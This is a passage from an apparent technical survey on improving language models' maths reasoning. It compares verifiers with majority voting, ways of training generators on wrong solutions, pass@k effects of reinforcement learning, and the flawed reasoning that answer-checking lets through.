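By itself, the classifier was a poor selector. Picking its highest-scoring solution was less accurate than a plain vote on all three mathematics benchmarks. It was useful in combination with the vote, either by weighting each vote by its score or through a rule that chooses the answer with the largest value of

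average score − 0.5 · ln K / (n + 1)

where K is the number of candidates and n the number that give the answer. With 32 candidates, the penalty is about 0.87 for an answer that appears once and 0.11 for one that appears 15 times. If scores run from 0 to 1, a lone correct solution needs an average score about 0.76 higher than that of the popular answer. The rule protects against rare mistakes that the classifier scores highly, but it gives up most correct answers that appear only once.

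The improvement over plain voting was only 0.8 to 2.5 points, but it required very little compute. Using the classifier to score 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem added 2% to the compute used to generate them. Heimdall, a trained verifier that writes out its reasoning, used about 76 times as much compute as the classifier to check each solution once. On a single H100 processor, generating the 32 solutions took about 24 minutes. The classifier scored them in 1.7 seconds, while Heimdall took 57 minutes to check all 32 twice.

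Montgomery and colleagues report that the classifier combined with voting beat Heimdall by up to 15.3 points at equal running time. That figure is misleading because it applies at 13.8 minutes, when by their timings Heimdall's system could only write one solution and check it twice, so it had no alternatives to choose from. At 15.7 minutes, enough for four solutions, the lead was 2.8 points. With two checks per solution, Heimdall overtook the classifier at about 22.5 minutes or, measured by compute, at the amount needed to generate about 35 solutions.

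Both verifiers had learned from wrong solutions, so the comparison doesn't measure the value of verifier training. It does show that training can produce a verifier fast enough to add almost no compute to sampling, an advantage that repeated votes can't reproduce. A developer with a small compute budget and no trained verifier will therefore usually do better by taking a plain vote over more candidates than by checking a few repeatedly.

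## Whether wrong solutions are better spent on the generator

A developer with labelled wrong solutions can use them to train either a verifier or the generator. Training the generator raises the probability that each candidate is correct, which leaves fewer errors for extra sampling or a verifier to make up for.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of this benefit in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. They had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems like those in GSM8K and MATH, with solutions, and fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on them. The error rate fell slowly with more data, roughly as D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on MATH, where D is the size of the synthetic dataset. Training the fine-tuned model on its own correct solutions to the same problems helped about as much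 as doubling D.

Adding more correct solutions to the same problems stopped helping, and on GSM8K it eventually made results worse. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to the answer check, which accepts any solution with a correct final answer, even if it contains wrong or irrelevant steps. To test this, they trained a model on solutions that reached the right answer despite inserted steps that usually lead to a wrong one. The model did worse than the one that had generated the solutions, and often wrote more such steps itself.

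Adding wrong solutions through ordinary DPO produced a generator no better than one fine-tuned on correct solutions alone. Each pair sets a whole correct solution against a whole wrong one, so training rewards every step in the first, including any bad ones, and penalises every step in the second, including the sound ones. Pairs of this kind had worked for V-STaR's verifier, which only had to rank solutions, though it became worse at writing them.

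The version that worked cuts off each wrong solution at the first step from which the model can't recover. To find that step, the model writes several completions after each step of the wrong solution. Setlur and colleagues used these to estimate the probability that at least one of five completions would reach the right answer, and chose the first step where this probability was lowest.

In the wrong solution about Andy's walk, suppose the first step says that he walks 50 metres to school, the second that 140 − 50 = 90 metres remain, and the third that the market is 90 metres away. If 60% of completions after the first step reach the right answer, at least one of five will do so with 99% probability. If no completion after the second or third step reaches it, the method picks the second step as the mistake. DPO then trains the model to prefer a correct solution to the wrong one cut off after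 that step, so it no longer penalizes the steps after the mistake.

This version matched the performance of fine-tuning on eight times as much synthetic data. The factor of eight applies to training data, so it doesn't mean that eight candidates sampled from this generator at inference are as good as 64 from another. According to the fitted curves, eight times the data reduces the error rate by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. The method also needs a lot of sampling during training. With eight wrong solutions per problem, five steps in each and five completions per step, it needs 200 completions per problem.

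In later work too, the choice of wrong solutions mattered. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trained a separate model to write wrong solutions with coherent reasoning. Generators trained on these did better than all the alternatives tested, while simpler ways of using wrong solutions often did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026) got better results from nearly correct solutions than from random pairs. Penalising a wrong solution can also suppress the content it shares with correct ones, which *ResRL* is designed to avoid.

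### Rewarding correct answers or penalising wrong ones

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers normally trains a model on its correct and wrong solutions together, which makes it hard to tell how much the wrong ones contribute. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained one version of each model only on its correct samples, to make those more probable, and another only on its wrong samples, to make those less probable. The models wrote eight solutions at a time to problems from MATH's 7,500-problem training set.

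The table shows coverage for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. GRPO and PPO are standard reinforcement learning methods that use both correct and wrong samples. The method in the last row also uses both, but gives correct samples a tenth of the weight.

| Training | MATH, 1 sample | MATH, 16 | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 sample | AIME 2025, 16 | AIME 2025, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2% | 91.6% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 22.2% | 46.7% |
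| GRPO | 76.3% | 90.6% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 28.4% | 50.0% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 26.6% | 43.3% |
| Correct samples only | 74.1% | 86.2% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 21.7% | 43.3% |
| Wrong samples only | 75.7% | 92.4% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 29.3% | 53.3% |
| Both, correct ones at a tenth | 76.6% | 92.4% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 29.7% | 56.7% |

With one sample at inference, the model trained only on correct samples and the one trained only on wrong samples perform similarly. On MATH, however, the correct-only model covers fewer problems with 256 samples than the wrong-only model does with 16, so sixteen times as much sampling did not make up for leaving wrong solutions out of the generator's training. The AIME results at 256 samples are weaker evidence because that test has only 30 problems, and the ten-point gap between the two models is a difference of three problems.

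This happens because of how each update changes the model's choice of the next word. Suppose the model gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 to two words that both lead to valid solutions, and 0.3 to a word that leads to a mistake. The model computes a raw score for each word, then turns the scores into probabilities. If it samples the first valid word and training rewards it, the update raises that word's score by an amount proportional to 0.25. On the same scale, it lowers the mistaken word's score by 0.15 and the other word's score by 0.10, even though that word is valid too. Many such updates concentrate the model on one way of solving the problem.

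If the model samples the mistaken word instead and training penalises it, the update pushes that word down by 0.21 and the two valid words up by 0.15 and 0.06, in proportion to the probability they already had. These updates stop once the model no longer makes the mistake, whereas rewards for correct answers continue.

This mechanism depends on the model already favouring good alternatives. Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with its long "thinking" mode switched off. Penalties alone raised its single-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, almost the 94.5% it scores with thinking switched on, while rewards alone did not improve it. The penalties seem to have brought out an ability the model already had. The published version of their study adds Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but most of the evidence comes from Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics for their size. Training on wrong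 samples alone for hundreds of steps also made performance decline, but including down-weighted correct samples avoided this.

### Whether the gains last at large K

In the table, GRPO adds 13 points on MATH with one sample but falls behind the base model with 16. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better with few samples, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 samples. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning helps a model find solutions more efficiently but doesn't teach it new ones. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result, since 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved had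 at least one sample with sound reasoning.

Several replies dispute the conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that a fair measure should require correct reasoning as well as a correct answer, and that the training does help by that measure. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) holds that coverage may narrow early in training and widen if training continues. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found nearly the reverse. Some problems that the base model had failed in 256 attempts became solvable, but as training continued, losses on other problems increasingly cancelled this gain.

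The type of task may matter too. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested models that use tools. On one category of task, the trained model started slightly behind but was four points ahead at 64 samples.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) provides the most careful measurements. Of nine publicly released models, only one showed a statistically convincing gain over its base model with few samples and a loss with many, and only narrowly. Limits on solution length could create or hide this reversal, because they cut off one model's solutions more often than the other's. But in controlled training runs, tested on 3,000 new problems, all four versions of GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 samples and stayed behind up to 4,096. A version trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout. So the reversal can be real, but it isn't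 a general property of trained models. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. In its model, when different problems rely on different solution strategies, any update that raises average single-attempt accuracy must lower success on some problem. If the losses reach the hardest problems, the base model does better with many samples.

Part of the difficulty is that GRPO learns nothing from wrong solutions to the hardest problems. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that GRPO weights each solution by its reward minus the group's average, so if all eight solutions fail, every weight is zero. Zhu and colleagues' penalty-only training used rewards without subtracting the average, so it still learned from such groups.

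Cai and colleagues instead used 256 samples per problem to find the limits of what a model could solve, trained it on a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and then applied GRPO. After three rounds, coverage at 256 samples averaged 9.8 points above the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5 points. The stronger model's solutions added new information, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to sampling or to the wrong solutions.

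Losing very rare solutions may matter little for a system that has to choose one answer. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 200 attempts and training reduces this to never. Coverage at 256 samples drops from 72% to zero. But a verifier that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones could not have achieved more than 8% accuracy on that problem, because its false positives would far outnumber the correct solutions. With an exact checker such as Lean, accuracy would fall from 72% to zero.

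### Copying solutions against learning from labels

A proof in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* favours learning from right-or-wrong labels over copying correct solutions. Yang's result for supervised fine-tuning might suggest that copying is safer for a large sampling budget, but the budget in the proof, H, is the number of tokens the model may use on one solution, not the number of candidates. The proof compares two methods. One copies n correct solutions from an expert. The other never sees the expert's work and instead uses n samples from the base model, each labelled right or wrong, for reinforcement learning or to train a verifier. A model scores one point for each token left in the budget when it reaches the answer.

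In the worst case, copying falls short of the best achievable score by at least about H/√n, while a simple method that uses labels falls short by at most about H/n. If n grows in proportion to H, the first shortfall grows as √H and the second stays constant, so the advantage of using labels grows with the budget.

The result requires that the base model's solutions to a problem vary widely in how quickly they succeed, and that the model have a reasonable chance of writing one better than its own average. If its solutions are all much alike, copying works well. Leaving out constants, the margin is 40 tokens with a budget of 1,600 and 80 with a budget of 6,400, so as a share of the budget it shrinks from 2.5% to 1.25%. Experiments with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters did show the gap widening.

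The theorem supports training on wrong solutions, but it doesn't show whether to train the generator or the verifier on them, because both count as using labels.

### One model for both jobs

A single model can also learn both to solve problems and to judge solutions. Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on Qwen2.5 models, using 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning for each. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and the share of correct verdicts on solutions written by another model.

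| Model size | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge | Judging, untrained | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained only to judge solutions became, on average, about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them. Their solutions were also shorter, averaging 1,152 tokens instead of 4,458 at 7B, so the same compute would generate almost four times as many candidates. Scores differed more on some benchmarks, such as AIME 2025, where the 7B model trained to judge scored 11.7% and the one trained to solve scored 18.1%.

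Chen and colleagues emphasise that learning to solve problems did not, in turn, make the models better judges. That is true of the two smaller models, but the 7B model got most of the same improvement from either kind of training. That would fit the success of strong reasoning models as untrained judges, but one model size is too little evidence to settle the question. Training on judging before solving, or alternating between the two, gave better results than training on solving alone.

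### Right answers from flawed reasoning

Heavy sampling can find correct solutions to harder training problems, but it also finds more solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. If a generator reasons soundly 30% of the time and 5% of its flawed solutions happen to end in the right answer, about 10% of the solutions that pass the answer check are flawed. On a problem where it reasons soundly only 2% of the time, 71% of the passing solutions are flawed.

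In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had human experts reread passing solutions to measure how many were flawed. They grouped problems by how many attempts the model needed to produce both a passing and a failing solution. The experts found flaws in 28% of the passing solutions where two attempts were enough, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. Two LLM judges flagged far fewer solutions, at most 24% even in the hardest group, so cleaning the data with a judge would leave many flawed solutions in.

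More sampling did not produce a better generator either. With DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, sampling two solutions per problem gave 5,246 training pairs and an average score of 21.7 on five benchmarks. Sampling 16 gave 16,241 pairs and a score of 20.7. Rao and colleagues therefore sample only two and, if both are wrong, show the model one of them with the right answer and ask for a correction. They keep the correction only if the model can work out the answer again from the correction's steps alone. This method scored 22.2, too close to 21.7 to show that the corrections helped on this model, but it took about a fifth of the processing time of the 16-sample version.

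### Choosing among the new generator's candidates

A better generator makes selection easier on the problems where it has improved. If the share of correct candidates rises from 30% to 60%, the number of wrong candidates per correct one falls from 2.33 to 0.67. The verifier's false positive rate could rise 3.5-fold before the accuracy ceiling fell below its old level. So the system may still improve with its old verifier, even if the remaining mistakes are more convincing.

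On problems where training did not help the generator, no gain offsets a loss in verifier accuracy. Suppose 3% of candidates for a problem are correct both before and after training, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions. If its false positive rate rises from 5% to 15% because the new generator's mistakes are more plausible, the ceiling drops from 0.36 to 0.16. A developer who improves the generator should therefore retest the verifier, especially on hard problems.

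Setlur and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues measured generators without a trained verifier, so their results don't show which use of a wrong solution would add more to best-of-K accuracy. But a developer can train both the generator and the verifier on the same wrong solution. Samples from the end of a reinforcement learning run contain the mistakes the new generator still makes, which are the most useful examples for training its verifier.
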